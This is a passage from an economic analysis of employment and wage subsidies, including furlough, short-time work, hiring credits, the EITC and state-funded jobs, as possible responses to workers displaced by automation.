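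Jobs can also benefit people other than the worker and the employer. Families and neighbourhoods may be better off when people work, apart from the income. Blanchard and colleagues point out that in a depressed economy one bankruptcy can seriously damage a firm's suppliers, and that banks ignore this when they decide whether to close a firm. But most jobs have such benefits, including those that the worker or the money might have gone to instead. The benefits are also hard to measure, so any industry in trouble can claim to provide a lot of them.

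The argument about skills fits into the formula more easily. People who are out of work for a long time may lose their skills and their contacts in the trade, and employers may become wary of them. If each idle hour costs the cashier $1 in future output, an hour at home is worth only $3 to society, and the subsidy can be as high as $9. This argument is strong in a slump, when the same skills will soon be useful again, but with automation the subsidised job may preserve skills that nobody will want. Five more years at the till would keep a cashier in the habit of working, but would also take up time the cashier could have spent learning another trade. If that opportunity is worth $2 an hour, the shadow wage rises and the subsidy should be lower.

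### Choosing which jobs to save

A subsidy can keep people in a declining trade, and may even draw new people in. If Parliament had topped up handloom weavers' pay in 1820, more people might have bought looms. To avoid this, officials would have to know which jobs have a future and which workers would otherwise be idle. Employers know more about both, but have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Deciding case by case also invites lobbying, and large or well-connected firms are likely to be best at it.

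Blanchard and colleagues wanted to reduce this danger by using fixed rules and relying on people who know the firm and have their own money at stake. Under their plan for firms with too much debt, the government would forgive part of what a firm owed it only if the firm's bank did the same. The government would forgive a larger share than the bank, perhaps by 30 percentage points, to reflect the firm's value to society. If the firm closed, the government would claim everything it was entitled to. A bank that thought the firm was hopeless would still close it, and officials wouldn't need to judge the firm's prospects themselves.

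In 2020 governments had to choose which jobs to save on an unprecedented scale. Job retention schemes kept workers on the payroll while they had little or nothing to do. By May, the schemes were supporting about 50 million jobs in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That was about ten times as many as in the financial crisis of 2008–09, according to the OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 lockdown and beyond*. In France, a third of employees were on such a scheme that month, compared with 1% in the financial crisis.

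### Furlough in Britain

Britain's version paid 80% of the wages of employees on furlough, a temporary leave of absence, up to £2,500 a month. At first, almost any employer could claim, whether or not the jobs were viable, and until July 2020 furloughed employees could not do any work for their employer.

The furlough scheme ran until September 2021 and cost £70 billion. HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) estimates that it saved about 4 million jobs. The estimate comes from comparing people who had started a job just before the cut-off date for furlough with people who had started just after it. The evaluation puts the net cost to the government at about £25 billion once extra tax revenue is included, so the scheme did not pay for itself but recovered almost two-thirds of what it cost. It puts the scheme's benefits to society at about four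 times its costs.

That ratio deserves some caution, partly because the departments were judging their own scheme. Joyce (2023), who reviewed the evaluation in draft, warns in *Government publishes new evidence on impacts of income and job protection schemes* that the estimate of jobs saved relies on people who had only just been hired, who may not be typical. The estimate could also be too low, since furlough kept whole businesses open and supported consumer spending, which would have saved other jobs. More importantly, the evaluation mostly compares furlough with doing nothing, and Joyce thinks few people would be surprised that furlough was better. The harder comparison is with a scheme that protected people's incomes but not their jobs, which is closer to what the United States did.

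The evaluation also reports that only 4.7% of the money went to employers who may not have needed it. Even so, if the scheme saved about 4 million of the 11.7 million jobs it supported, most of the supported jobs would probably have survived without it. Another 5.1% of the money was lost to error and fraud, most often because employers claimed for people who were working.

### The "viable jobs" policy

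By September 2020 the British government wanted to be more selective. Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, told Parliament in his *2020 Statement on New Support for Business* that it was "fundamentally wrong to hold people in jobs that only exist inside the furlough". He announced a replacement, the Job Support Scheme, that would support only viable jobs, defined as those in which the employee worked at least a third of their normal hours. The employer would pay for those hours, and the employer and the government would together pay two-thirds of the wages for the remaining hours.

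Alison Thewliss, a Scottish National Party MP, replied that the finance minister should not decide which businesses were viable. Theatres and exhibition centres had no work for their staff because of government restrictions, and they might do perfectly well once those ended. Her objection exposes a flaw in the test. Hours worked in November 2020 show how much a firm needed a worker then, whereas the subsidy formula depends on whether the job will recover and what the worker would do without it. A closed theatre would have failed the test even if it was certain to reopen, while an office café with a third of its old customers would have passed even if most of those customers were going to work from home for good.

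The scheme's cost to employers was a second problem. In *The Winter (Economy Plan) is coming*, published by the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, Bell, Brewer and colleagues (2020) considered a firm with two employees on £1,400 a month and enough work for one. Dismissing one would leave the firm paying £1,500 a month, including payroll tax. Keeping both on half their hours would cost it over £2,000, even with the government's subsidy for sharing out the work, because it would have to pay them for some of the time they didn't work. Sunak told Parliament that the scheme "absolutely does incentivise" shorter hours, but on these figures it did so only for employers that already had a strong reason to keep both people.

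A separate bonus of £1,000 for each furloughed worker kept on until the end of January 2021 would have changed employers' decisions only about staff earning between £625 and £1,020 a month, about a tenth of employees. Bell and colleagues wanted to abolish the bonus and use the money to cut employers' contributions to almost nothing.

The new scheme never took effect, so nobody found out how it would have worked. It was due to start on 1 November 2020, but the day before, the government announced another lockdown, extended furlough and postponed its replacement, as JD Supra reported.

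Sunak has since become more critical of the whole effort. In July 2026 he wrote in *The Times* that pandemic support had kept alive firms that "would and should" have failed, because there had been no time to tell weak firms from viable ones. *Sunak admits Covid bailouts were a mistake* (Jones, 2026) reports his point that nearly one in ten listed British companies now earns barely enough to service its debts. But that share has doubled since the financial crisis, so the pandemic can't have caused all of the increase. Pandemic support also included cheap loans and tax relief, which may have done more than furlough to keep weak firms going. The official evaluation found that furlough did not stop enough workers from changing jobs to harm productivity much.

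The redundancy figures are also inconclusive. Redundancies jumped in autumn 2020, at about the time employers first had to pay part of the cost of furlough. Joyce points out that the government may have asked employers to contribute too early, destroying viable jobs, or too late, after spending the summer supporting jobs with no future. When furlough ended a year later, it was still supporting more than a million jobs, yet unemployment hardly rose. Either the scheme ended at the right time or many of those jobs had not needed help for months.

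### Making employers pay a share

The OECD accepted that telling viable jobs from unviable ones is inherently difficult. It recommended that governments get employers to do it, by gradually raising the employer's share of the cost of hours not worked. Employers will then pay to keep only the workers they expect to need again. France began doing this in June 2020, when it raised the cost to most employers of keeping an idle worker from nothing to about 10% of normal labour costs. It planned to raise the figure to 24% in November, with exemptions until the end of the year for sectors still under restrictions.

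The OECD also recommended time limits that governments could extend if the crisis continued. In Switzerland during the financial crisis, firms tended to leave the subsidy scheme as soon as they could manage without it, while those that stayed until the time limit often ended up dismissing people. To shift support from jobs to workers, the OECD recommended bringing payments closer to ordinary unemployment benefits, offering training, and encouraging people on reduced hours to register with the employment service and look for another job.

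Blanchard and colleagues were warier of charging employers for idle workers, because an employer can avoid the charge by dismissing a worker as well as by bringing them back. They preferred to subsidise the hours people worked. Bell and colleagues had a similar worry about British pubs and hotels, where staff don't stay long and are easy to replace. An employer there might refuse to pay even a small share of the cost of keeping a waiter, although it would need one again by summer.

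These disagreements matter for automation because a charge on employers shows whether they want a worker back, but not whether the worker would otherwise be idle. An employer's interest in getting the worker back depends on whether the job will recover and how costly the worker would be to replace. In the pandemic the government needed to know both things, but when a machine has taken over a job for good, it only needs to know whether the worker would otherwise be idle. A supermarket's refusal to share the cost of keeping a cashier doesn't show how likely the cashier is to find work elsewhere.

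### Short-time work in Italy

Most European job retention schemes were versions of short-time work, in which a firm cuts hours instead of jobs and the government makes up part of the lost pay. Germany's *Kurzarbeit* is the best-known example. Because the payment rises with the hours lost, more of the money goes to firms in trouble. In an OECD simulation of about a million European firms, 22% of jobs were at risk because their employers would run out of cash. Short-time work reduced that share by 10 percentage points, while an ordinary wage subsidy with the same budget reduced it by 7.

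Giupponi and Landais (2019), in *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions*, studied Italian firms and workers during and after the long slump that followed 2008. They compared firms that were eligible for Italy's scheme, the Cassa Integrazione, with similar firms that were not. In firms that used the scheme, hours per employee were 40% lower and the number of employees was 40% higher. Total hours therefore did not increase, and the scheme shared the work among more people, as intended.

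Firms could claim the subsidy for up to a year, and the extra jobs disappeared soon after the payments stopped. Two years after going on short-time work, people were no more likely to have a job, and had no higher income, than similar people whose employers were ineligible and had laid them off at the start.

The main reason seems to be that the wrong firms signed up. Firms that had been among the least productive before the recession were three times as likely to use the scheme as more productive ones, and it saved fewer jobs at those firms. Research on France found the same pattern. Keeping people at weak firms also made it harder for better firms to recruit. In parts of Italy where more workers were on short-time work, firms that didn't use the scheme hired fewer people and grew more slowly.

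Even so, Giupponi and Landais conclude that Italy was better off with the scheme. They estimate that without it, productivity would have been about 2% higher, but unemployment would have been almost 2% higher and overall welfare about 2% lower. Workers put a high value on a year of secure income when there were hardly any other jobs. People who were already unemployed also benefited, because they faced less competition for vacancies. The shadow wage was low, so society gave up little by keeping someone at a weak firm. Expanding the scheme would have done little good. Giupponi told Bocconi University that short-time work suits temporary shocks better than permanent ones, and that charging firms a share of the cost could attract a better selection of firms.

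### Protecting the job or the worker

Governments can also combine job subsidies with unemployment benefits. In *Labor Market Policies During an Epidemic*, Birinci, Karahan and colleagues (2020) modelled the American economy in the pandemic to find the best way to divide a fixed sum between the two. Payroll subsidies alone gave a benefit equivalent to a 0.76% rise in people's lifetime spending, compared with 0.18% for higher unemployment benefits alone. Workers in the model become more productive the longer they stay in a job, and a layoff can erase that gain.

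If the government could use both, however, the best plan put 20% of the money into payroll subsidies and 80% into unemployment benefits. A fairly small subsidy was enough to save the most productive jobs. Beyond that point, further subsidies would have gone to jobs less worth saving, and the money did more good as income for people who had lost their jobs. Workers in the model can't move between sectors. Birinci and colleagues note that if some sectors had to shrink permanently, subsidies could delay the move to new work, and an even larger share should probably go to benefits.

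Automation is an extreme case of a sector shrinking for good. The efficiency argument still justifies paying for work if people would otherwise be idle, but it gives no reason to prefer their old employer. Suppose the cashier's work would be worth $9 an hour to a laundry after overheads. That is also below the $12 floor, so neither the shop nor the laundry will employ the cashier without a subsidy. A subsidy of $5 an hour tied to the old job keeps the cashier at the till, producing $7 an hour. If the cashier could take the subsidy to any employer, $3 an hour would be enough to get them hired at the laundry, where they would produce $2 an hour more.

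## Topping up low wages

If the cashier's work will never again be worth the $12 floor, a subsidy has to last as long as the cashier works. Governments can pay it to employers, usually by cutting their taxes on low-paid staff, or to workers, as a supplement to their pay. Some of the money paid to employers can end up with workers, and some of the money paid to workers can end up with employers.

### Who gains from a subsidy

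Suppose the government gives every worker in a trade an extra $1 an hour. More people apply for jobs, so employers can fill them at lower pay, and part of the dollar reaches employers. If employers get the dollar instead, they compete for staff and bid up pay, so part of it reaches workers. Where pay can move freely, the split is the same in both cases:

workers' share = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

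The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when labour becomes 1% cheaper. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which people offer more work when pay rises by 1%. Whichever group responds less, employers or workers, gets more of the wage subsidy.

Katz (1996), in *Wage Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, guessed that the demand elasticity for low-wage Americans was about 0.5 and the supply elasticity about 0.4, so workers would get 56% of a subsidy. On a job paying $12 an hour, a 10% subsidy is $1.20, of which workers would get 67 cents and employers 53 cents. Employment would rise by about 2%. Katz was far from sure of these numbers. Some research on minimum wages suggested a demand elasticity as low as 0.1, in which case workers would get a fifth of the subsidy.

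A wage floor changes the result. If the floor holds pay at $12 and more people want jobs than can find them, employers can hire more workers without raising pay. The subsidy then cuts the cost of labour by the full 10% and affects only the number of jobs, not pay. The table applies a $1.20 subsidy to 100 workers.

| Situation | Change in pay | Change in employment | Cost to the government per extra hour of work |
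|---|---|---|---|
| Pay free to move, demand elasticity 0.5 | +5.6% | +2.2% | $55 |
| Pay free to move, demand elasticity 0.1 | +2.0% | +0.8% | $151 |
| Pay stuck at the floor, demand elasticity 0.5 | 0% | +5.0% | $25 |

The costs look alarming because the government also subsidises the hundred people who already had jobs. Most of that money is deadweight if the aim is to create jobs, but if the aim is to raise low pay, the 67 cents an hour that existing workers gain is the intended result.

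When the wage floor is a legal minimum, it also matters who receives the payment. The shop can pay at most $7 for the cashier's hour but must pay $12. Giving the shop $5 saves the job, but giving it to the cashier does not, because the shop still has to pay $12. If the $12 is instead the lowest wage the cashier will accept, a $5 supplement to the cashier works just as well, since the cashier will then accept $7 from the shop. Katz concluded that when a minimum wage binds, payments to employers do more for employment and payments to workers do more for take-home pay.

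Some low-paid people live in well-off households, and a subsidy can easily take family income into account only if it is paid to workers rather than employers. Partly for this reason, *Employee-Based Versus Employer-Based Subsidies to Low-Wage Workers* (Dickert-Conlin and Holtz-Eakin, 1999) modestly favours paying workers.

### From Kaldor to Phelps

Wicksell had already proposed topping up low wages from public funds. In the 1930s, with unemployment high, Cecil Pigou and then Nicholas Kaldor, in *Wage Subsidies as a Remedy for Unemployment* (1936), studied when an employment subsidy would pay for itself.

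If 100 workers earn $12 an hour, a 1% wage subsidy costs the government $12 an hour. If each unemployed person receives benefits worth $6 an hour, the subsidy must create two jobs to recover its cost, which requires an elasticity of labour demand of at least 2. At Katz's elasticity of 0.5, the government would recover a quarter of the cost. A general subsidy is therefore unlikely to pay for itself through lower benefits alone, even if wages stay at the floor.

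Edmund Phelps, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2006, made the best-known modern case for subsidising low wages in *Rewarding Work* (1997). He thought low pay had driven many people out of the labour force and done widespread damage to poor neighbourhoods. He proposed a subsidy of $3 an hour for the lowest-paid jobs, which would raise a $4 wage to $7. The subsidy would shrink to almost nothing as pay approached $10. Employers would deduct it from their payroll and corporate taxes, according to FEE's hostile review, *Rewarding Work* (1998). Phelps expected firms to hire more low-paid workers and the tighter labour market to push up their pay, according to the Center on Capitalism and Society, his research centre at Columbia University.

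Phelps preferred a wage subsidy to welfare because he thought income without work encourages people to leave the labour force, which makes them less employable. He also valued self-support for its own sake. In *Poverty as Injustice* (Phelps, 2020), he called work "the only available avenue to personal fulfillment" for most people. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who favours a basic income, strongly disagreed. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, he noted that Phelps would restrict the subsidy to full-time workers, and thought it would be terrible to persuade low-paid women that their dignity lay in full-time submission to a boss.

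Subsidising low wages may not raise employment permanently. In one model from Hian Teck Hoon and Phelps's chapter in *Designing Inclusion* (Phelps, 2003), low-wage workers work more hours at first, but higher pay lets them build up savings, and they eventually return to their old hours, though their take-home pay stays higher.

In the other model, the subsidy raises employment permanently. Firms lose the money they spent on training when a worker quits, so they offer high pay to keep people, and at that pay there are fewer jobs than people who want them. The subsidy makes low-paid workers more eager to stay. Firms can then spend less on preventing resignations, which makes it profitable to hire more people.

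### Widerquist's objection

Phelps claimed that the whole subsidy would go to workers. He argued that employers end up paying each worker what that worker produces, and that if more workers of the same kind appear, firms eventually invest enough to employ them all at the old wage. In the incidence formula, this makes the demand elasticity infinite and workers' share 100%.

But Phelps also criticised the earned income tax credit (EITC), a yearly payment to low-income American workers. He said it lowers the wages employers pay, which hurts low-paid workers who don't qualify for it. That can happen only if the elasticity of demand for labour is limited. In *Problems with Wage Subsidies*, Widerquist (2008) accused Phelps of using one theory of prices to defend his own scheme and another to attack its rivals. If the EITC lowers the wages employers pay, Phelps's subsidy must lower them too.

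Widerquist also thought an infinite demand elasticity had absurd implications. It would mean that if every man in America woke up with the skills of a professional basketball player, they would all eventually earn a professional's salary. It would also mean that a minimum wage above what unskilled workers produce would eventually eliminate all their jobs, though many people have worked at the minimum wage for decades.

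The assumption is less odd than these examples suggest. In Hoon and Phelps's chapter, which came out before Widerquist's article, it follows from a standard model of a small country that borrows at the world interest rate. Capital flows in until each worker has as much equipment as before, so extra workers don't lower pay. But the United States is not a small country, and under the same assumption Phelps's charge against the EITC would fail. And in the chapter's model of staff turnover, firms' hourly labour costs do fall, so workers don't get the whole subsidy. Widerquist is right that the book is inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show how much of the subsidy employers would keep.

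He also calculated that the worst-paid workers might end up with only $6.01 an hour, because the book's detailed schedule pays the full $3 on wages from $3.01 to $4. The legal minimum was then $5.15, and Phelps himself had described serious hardship at wages below $10.

### Replacing the minimum wage

Some economists would replace the minimum wage with a subsidy. Writing on Econlib in 2018, Scott Sumner proposed abolishing all minimum wages and topping up whatever the market then paid. In his example, entry-level pay settles at $9 an hour and the government wants workers to get $14. The subsidy would have to be about $6 an hour, not $5, because it would attract more people into work and push the employer's wage down to $8.

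Sumner assumed that workers would get five-sixths of the subsidy, because he thought demand for labour was much more elastic than supply. With Katz's elasticities, the same $5 raise would require a subsidy of about $9, and employers would pay only $5 of the new wage. The formula is less reliable for changes this large, but the budget clearly depends on the share of the subsidy that reaches workers, which nobody knows well.

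Glasner and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, have a more detailed plan. The government would set a target wage of 80% of the national median, or $16 in 2024, and pay 80% of the gap between that and the employer's wage:

subsidy = 80% × ($16 − employer's wage)

Someone on $8 an hour would take home $14.40, and someone on $12 would take home $15.20. The top-up would arrive with each pay cheque. For a full-time worker on $8, it would cost taxpayers $12,800 a year.

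They chose 80% because a full top-up would give neither side any reason to want a raise, but 80% still leaves only a weak reason. One of Sumner's readers asked why anyone would take a hard job as a cook at $13 an hour when an easier one as a cashier paid $8. Under the 80% rule, the cook would take home only $1 an hour more. That could discourage a displaced worker from training for better-paid work. The subsidy doesn't discourage longer hours in the same way, because it applies to each hour separately.

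The rule also makes it easier for employers to capture the subsidy. Suppose a job pays $10 today. If the employer kept paying that, the government would add $4.80 and the worker would take home $14.80. With Katz's elasticities, however, the employer's wage would fall to about $7.50. The government would then add $6.80 and the worker would take home $14.30, while the employer would save $2.50 in wages.

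Economic Innovation Group's *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2* answers this objection by arguing that workers would notice a pay cut and that rivals could poach them. But because the subsidy would offset most of any change in pay, a worker whose employer cut pay from $10 to $8 would lose only 40 cents, and would gain only 40 cents by moving to a rival offering $2 more. The think tank accepts that employers might pay less, and its stronger argument is that everyone who qualifies would still take home more than before.

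One advantage of a minimum wage is that it needs no money from the government. If a legislature abolished it and later cut the subsidy, low-paid workers would have neither. Scott Alexander, in *The death of wages is sin*, feared an economy in which masses of people work for $3 an hour and nobody has much incentive to help them. He thought society would be more likely to act if the same people were unemployed and on benefits.

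### Speenhamland

England once came close to a full top-up. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, Berkshire magistrates met in Speenhamland and tied a minimum weekly income to the price of a loaf. When a gallon loaf cost a shilling, a labourer was to have three shillings a week for himself, plus one and a half for his wife and the same for each child. If his family earned less than this, the parish would pay the difference.

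A man with a wife and two children was therefore entitled to seven and a half shillings. If he earned six, the parish added one and a half. If the farmer then cut his pay to five, the parish added two and a half. The labourer lost nothing, and the farmer saved a shilling at the expense of other ratepayers.

In 1834 a royal commission blamed such allowances for low wages, idleness and large families, and Parliament passed a much harsher poor law. Historians have since challenged the commission's verdict. Mark Blaug, in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), argued that low pay and seasonal unemployment in the rural south had led to the allowances, rather than the reverse. Fred Block and Margaret Somers, in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), concluded that the commissioners had picked evidence to suit views they already held. They also found that the bread scale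 was less common than its fame suggests, and that many parishes used it mainly when bread was expensive.

Speenhamland is therefore poor evidence that topping up wages ruins workers. But farmers did have an incentive to cut pay, which is why modern schemes reduce the top-up by less than the full amount of any pay rise.

### Why hiring credits fail

Many governments try to save money by subsidising only new jobs or disadvantaged workers. If they subsidise each job a firm adds, nobody knows how many of those jobs it would have added anyway. America's New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977–78 rewarded firms whose payroll grew by more than 2% in a year. A shrinking firm got nothing for dismissing fewer people, and a fast-growing firm that had reached the $100,000 limit got nothing for hiring more. A credit for each new recruit can encourage firms to replace staff more often. Katz pointed out that if officials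 offer money to firms that are about to lay people off, other firms will threaten layoffs too.

Only some of the jobs a government subsidises are additional. Some would have existed anyway, and some go to eligible people at the expense of others who don't qualify. The cost of a genuinely new job is

subsidy per job ÷ (1 − share that would have existed anyway − share taken from other workers)

The Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, which ran for most of the period from 1979 to 1994, gave American employers up to half of the first $6,000 they paid a disadvantaged recruit in the first year. Employers claimed it for only about 10% of the eligible young people they hired, according to *Applying for Entitlements*.

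Katz estimated the effect of the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit from a rule change in January 1989, when disadvantaged people aged 23 and 24 lost their eligibility while those aged 18 to 22 kept it. Employment in the group that lost it fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the others. Katz concluded that 40–52% of the subsidised jobs in that group were jobs its members would not otherwise have had, though some may have come at other workers' expense. The estimate is shaky because the group's employment had started to slip in 1988, before the change.

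Targeting a wage subsidy can also backfire. In Dayton, Ohio, in 1980–81, researchers randomly divided welfare recipients into three groups. One group received vouchers that an employer could exchange for cash, and another received vouchers for a tax credit. The third received no vouchers and was not told that employers could claim a tax credit for hiring its members. In *Are targeted wage subsidies harmful?* (1985), Gary Burtless reported that people with either kind of voucher were significantly less likely to find a job. He attributed this to stigma, because employers could see from the voucher that the applicant was on welfare. In a similar experiment in Wisconsin, people trained to mention their eligibility also did worse.

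Vouchers sometimes help people find work. In *Experimental estimates of the impact of wage subsidies*, Dubin and Rivers studied a trial among people receiving unemployment insurance, about a third of whom refused the voucher. Those who refused tended to be more skilled, which made voucher holders look slow to find work. After correcting for this, they found that a voucher substantially improved a participant's chances. Stigma still did harm in the trial by putting off more skilled people.

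The best evidence on hiring credits concerns the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which replaced the targeted credit in 1996. It covered up to 40% of a recruit's first-year wages and subsidised more than two million hires a year. About two-thirds of these recruits received food assistance, and since 2007 people in that group had qualified only until they turned 40. *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, 2026) used Wisconsin records to compare people on either side of age limits like this one. It also examined what happened when the rules changed and when firms began claiming the credit. It found no effect on hiring, earnings or how long people kept their jobs.

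Their estimates are unusually precise. An earlier draft, *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, rules out a rise in hiring of more than 0.2 percentage points and estimates that 97% of subsidised recruits would have got the job anyway. At that rate, a $1,000 credit costs more than $33,000 per additional hire. At the rates Katz estimated for the older scheme, it would cost $1,900 to $2,500. Half of Wisconsin's subsidies went to 48 firms.

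The credit couldn't change many hiring decisions because the managers making them didn't know which applicants qualified. Even among firms that claimed the credit, fewer than a fifth of application forms asked for the information needed to determine this. Many firms that did ask kept the answers from those managers, partly because favouring eligible applicants might lead to a discrimination lawsuit.

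The credit expired at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025*. In October 2026 more than 470 business organisations asked Congress to revive it with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2026). Backdating would pay firms for hires they had already made without the credit, except that some firms may have hired people in the hope of a revival.

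### Simpler subsidies in France and Sweden

Employers respond more when they can easily see which jobs qualify. In December 2008 France began refunding payroll taxes to firms with fewer than ten employees when they hired someone at or near the minimum wage. Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon, in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019), found that the credit increased employment and did not affect wages, as the theory predicts when a wage floor binds.

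"The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits" warns against assuming that a permanent credit would work as well as the temporary French one. The French credit was cheap partly because it was temporary and partly because firms didn't expect it, so they couldn't delay hiring until it began. In the paper's model, a permanent credit in a market with flexible wages costs far more per job.

Between 2007 and 2009 Sweden cut employers' payroll tax for workers under about 26 from roughly 31% of pay to 15%, and it kept a reduced rate until the mid-2010s. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim compared young workers with slightly older ones in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019). Employment among the young rose by 2–3 percentage points, but their pay did not rise relative to older colleagues' pay.

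The incidence formula would not capture all of the effects. Firms with many young workers received the largest tax cuts, and they expanded and raised pay for staff of all ages. Employers therefore shared some of the money, but not specifically with the young workers the government intended it for. Because the rate depended only on age, firms did not have to fill in forms or ask awkward questions.

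### Tax credits for workers

The American EITC avoids stigma in a different way, since employers don't need to know who receives it. The credit rises with a worker's yearly earnings, levels off and then shrinks. In 2025 it was worth up to $8,046 to a family with three or more children, but at most $649 to a worker with none.

For years economists regarded the Earned Income Tax Credit as a proven way to draw people into work. In *Labor Supply Response to the Earned Income Tax Credit* (1996), Nada Eissa and Jeffrey Liebman compared single women with and without children before and after Congress expanded the credit in 1986. Labour force participation among the mothers rose by up to 2.8 percentage points relative to the women without children.

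Henrik Kleven challenged this consensus in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, first circulated in 2019. He examined every federal expansion, as well as state credits, and found a clear rise in mothers' employment only after the 1993 expansion. That expansion coincided with a strong economy and with welfare reforms that pushed single mothers to find jobs, so he doubted that the credit caused the rise. Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach and Michael Strain replied in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit* (2021) that employment among single mothers rose after most expansions since 1975. The dispute is largely about how to separate the credit's effect from that of other changes affecting mothers at the same time.

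Randomised trials avoid that problem. In the Paycheck Plus trial in New York, the research organisation MDRC recruited about 6,000 low-income single adults without dependent children and offered half of them a bonus of up to $2,000 a year for three years. The bonus raised their incomes and increased employment by about 2 percentage points. A second trial, in Atlanta, produced no clear increase in employment. Cash supplements had better results in MDRC's earlier trials, where they raised both employment and income among long-term welfare recipients, according to The American Prospect.

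If Kleven is right, the EITC does little to create jobs but is a good way to raise incomes, because people who don't work more in response to the credit don't push wages down. In the formula, workers get the whole benefit when the elasticity of labour supply is zero.

### When the work stays cheap

Temporary subsidies suit people who can become more productive. Bartik, an economist who is relatively optimistic about wage subsidies, argues that a few months in a subsidised job can teach lasting habits and skills. One strategy in a large American trial under the Job Training Partnership Act combined job-search help with subsidies of half the wage for up to six months. Katz reports that, over thirty months, adult women assigned to this strategy earned 15% more than a control group and adult men 10% more, but it did not help young people who had left school.

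That is little help to a cashier whose marginal product is low because a machine is cheap. Six months at the till won't raise the most an employer would pay the cashier, and when a hiring credit runs out, the cashier's marginal product is still as far below the wage floor as before. Such workers need a continuing subsidy, and the evidence favours one that applies automatically to low hourly pay or to some other feature that employers can see without asking.

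Where a minimum wage keeps pay from falling, the easiest way to subsidise low-wage jobs is to cut employers' payroll tax, but the subsidy can't exceed the tax itself. American employers pay 7.65% in payroll tax, which is 92 cents on a $12 wage, and the cashier's job is $5 short of being viable. Closing that gap would take cash payments to employers, or a lower minimum wage combined with payments to workers.

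Glasner and Ozimek's plan would help if the cashier moved to the laundry. If no higher minimum wage applied, the laundry could pay up to $9, and the cashier would take home as much as $14.60 with the subsidy. Glasner and Ozimek also suggest widening the range of eligible wages if AI pushes many people into worse-paid jobs. But their plan excludes jobs that pay less than the federal minimum of $7.25, so it would not cover the shop, which can pay at most $7.

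The exclusion is meant to prevent fraud. Without it, the government would add $8.80 to a $5 wage, so an employer could pay someone $5 to do nothing, take back most of the subsidy, and leave both better off. Below about $7.11, the subsidy exceeds the wage and fake jobs become profitable. The people whose work is worth least are therefore the hardest to help with a top-up, and may need a job that the state funds in full.

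## Jobs paid for by the state

A subsidy that covers the whole wage may still not get someone hired. If a worker adds $5 an hour to what a firm sells but needs $6 an hour of supervision and equipment, the firm loses $1 an hour even when the government pays the whole wage. To get this person a job, the government has to pay the firm more than the wage or employ the person itself.

### What such a job costs

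The cost to the budget is smaller than the wage bill suggests:

net cost = wage + other costs − benefits saved − tax paid − income from sales

Suppose a worker earns $12 an hour, pays $1 an hour in tax, and would otherwise receive $6 an hour in benefits. The gross cost is $18 an hour and the net cost is $6.

Wages, benefits and taxes are transfers, so they don't count as costs to society. Each hour of the job uses $6 of supervision, plus whatever the worker would have done at home, and produces $5 of output. The job therefore loses at least $1 an hour, unless working benefits the worker or the neighbourhood in ways that don't appear in sales.

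Output can be hard to value when nobody buys it, as with a tidier park, because there are no prices to go by as there are for a laundry. If an official values the tidying at what it cost, every job will seem worthwhile.

### Flex jobs in Denmark

Denmark created flex jobs in 1998 for people whose capacity to work is permanently reduced and who can't get or keep an ordinary job. They do ordinary work for private firms and public bodies. Since a reform in 2013, the employer has paid only for the work actually done, and the municipality has topped up the worker's income by an amount that shrinks as pay rises. If someone spends twenty hours at work and does ten hours' worth, the employer pays for ten.

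The top-up costs the government little extra if the worker would otherwise have drawn a disability pension, but a lot if the worker would have managed in an ordinary job. *Evaluating Labour Market Effects of Wage Subsidies for the Disabled* (Nabanita Datta Gupta and Mona Larsen, 2010) compared people in the target group with similar people who did not qualify, and estimated that flex jobs raised the target group's employment by 33 percentage points, from 44% before the scheme. That increase includes the flex jobs themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone moved on to unsubsidised work.

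This design needs somebody to measure how much less a person can do than a healthy colleague. It would not help the supermarket cashier, who works as fast as ever and so would show no loss of working capacity.

### Samhall in Sweden

Sweden's main sheltered employer is Samhall, a state-owned company founded in 1980. It employs more than 20,000 people whose disabilities limit their capacity to work and who can't find a job elsewhere. The public employment service decides who qualifies. Samhall's staff clean offices, wash laundry, pack goods and work in warehouses, at wages set by collective agreement. The company sells these services at market prices so that it doesn't undercut competitors. The state pays it a yearly grant, which makes up more than half of its income, for the extra cost of employing people who need more time and support.

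Samhall has paying customers, so much of its output has a market value. But customers expect the work on time, which gives managers a reason to keep their most capable staff. The government wants those people to move to ordinary employers, and sets a yearly target for how many should. Only a few per cent of staff leave this way.

### Germany's subsidy for the very long-term unemployed

Since 2019 Germany has paid ordinary employers to hire some long-term unemployed people. To qualify, people must be over 25, have received basic income support for at least six of the last seven years, and have been jobless for most of that time. Disabled people and parents qualify after five years. According to IAB-Forum (2024), the subsidy lasts at most five years, covering 100% of wages for the first two years and then falling by 10 percentage points a year. For a job that pays €24,000 a year, the government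 pays €105,600 over five years and the employer pays €14,400.

The state recovers some of that money by paying less in benefits. BAGFW, which represents Germany's welfare charities, reports that 67% of participants stopped needing basic income support when they took the job (BAGFW, 2021). About 54,000 people were in subsidised work in October 2020, including those on a shorter scheme that started at the same time as this one.

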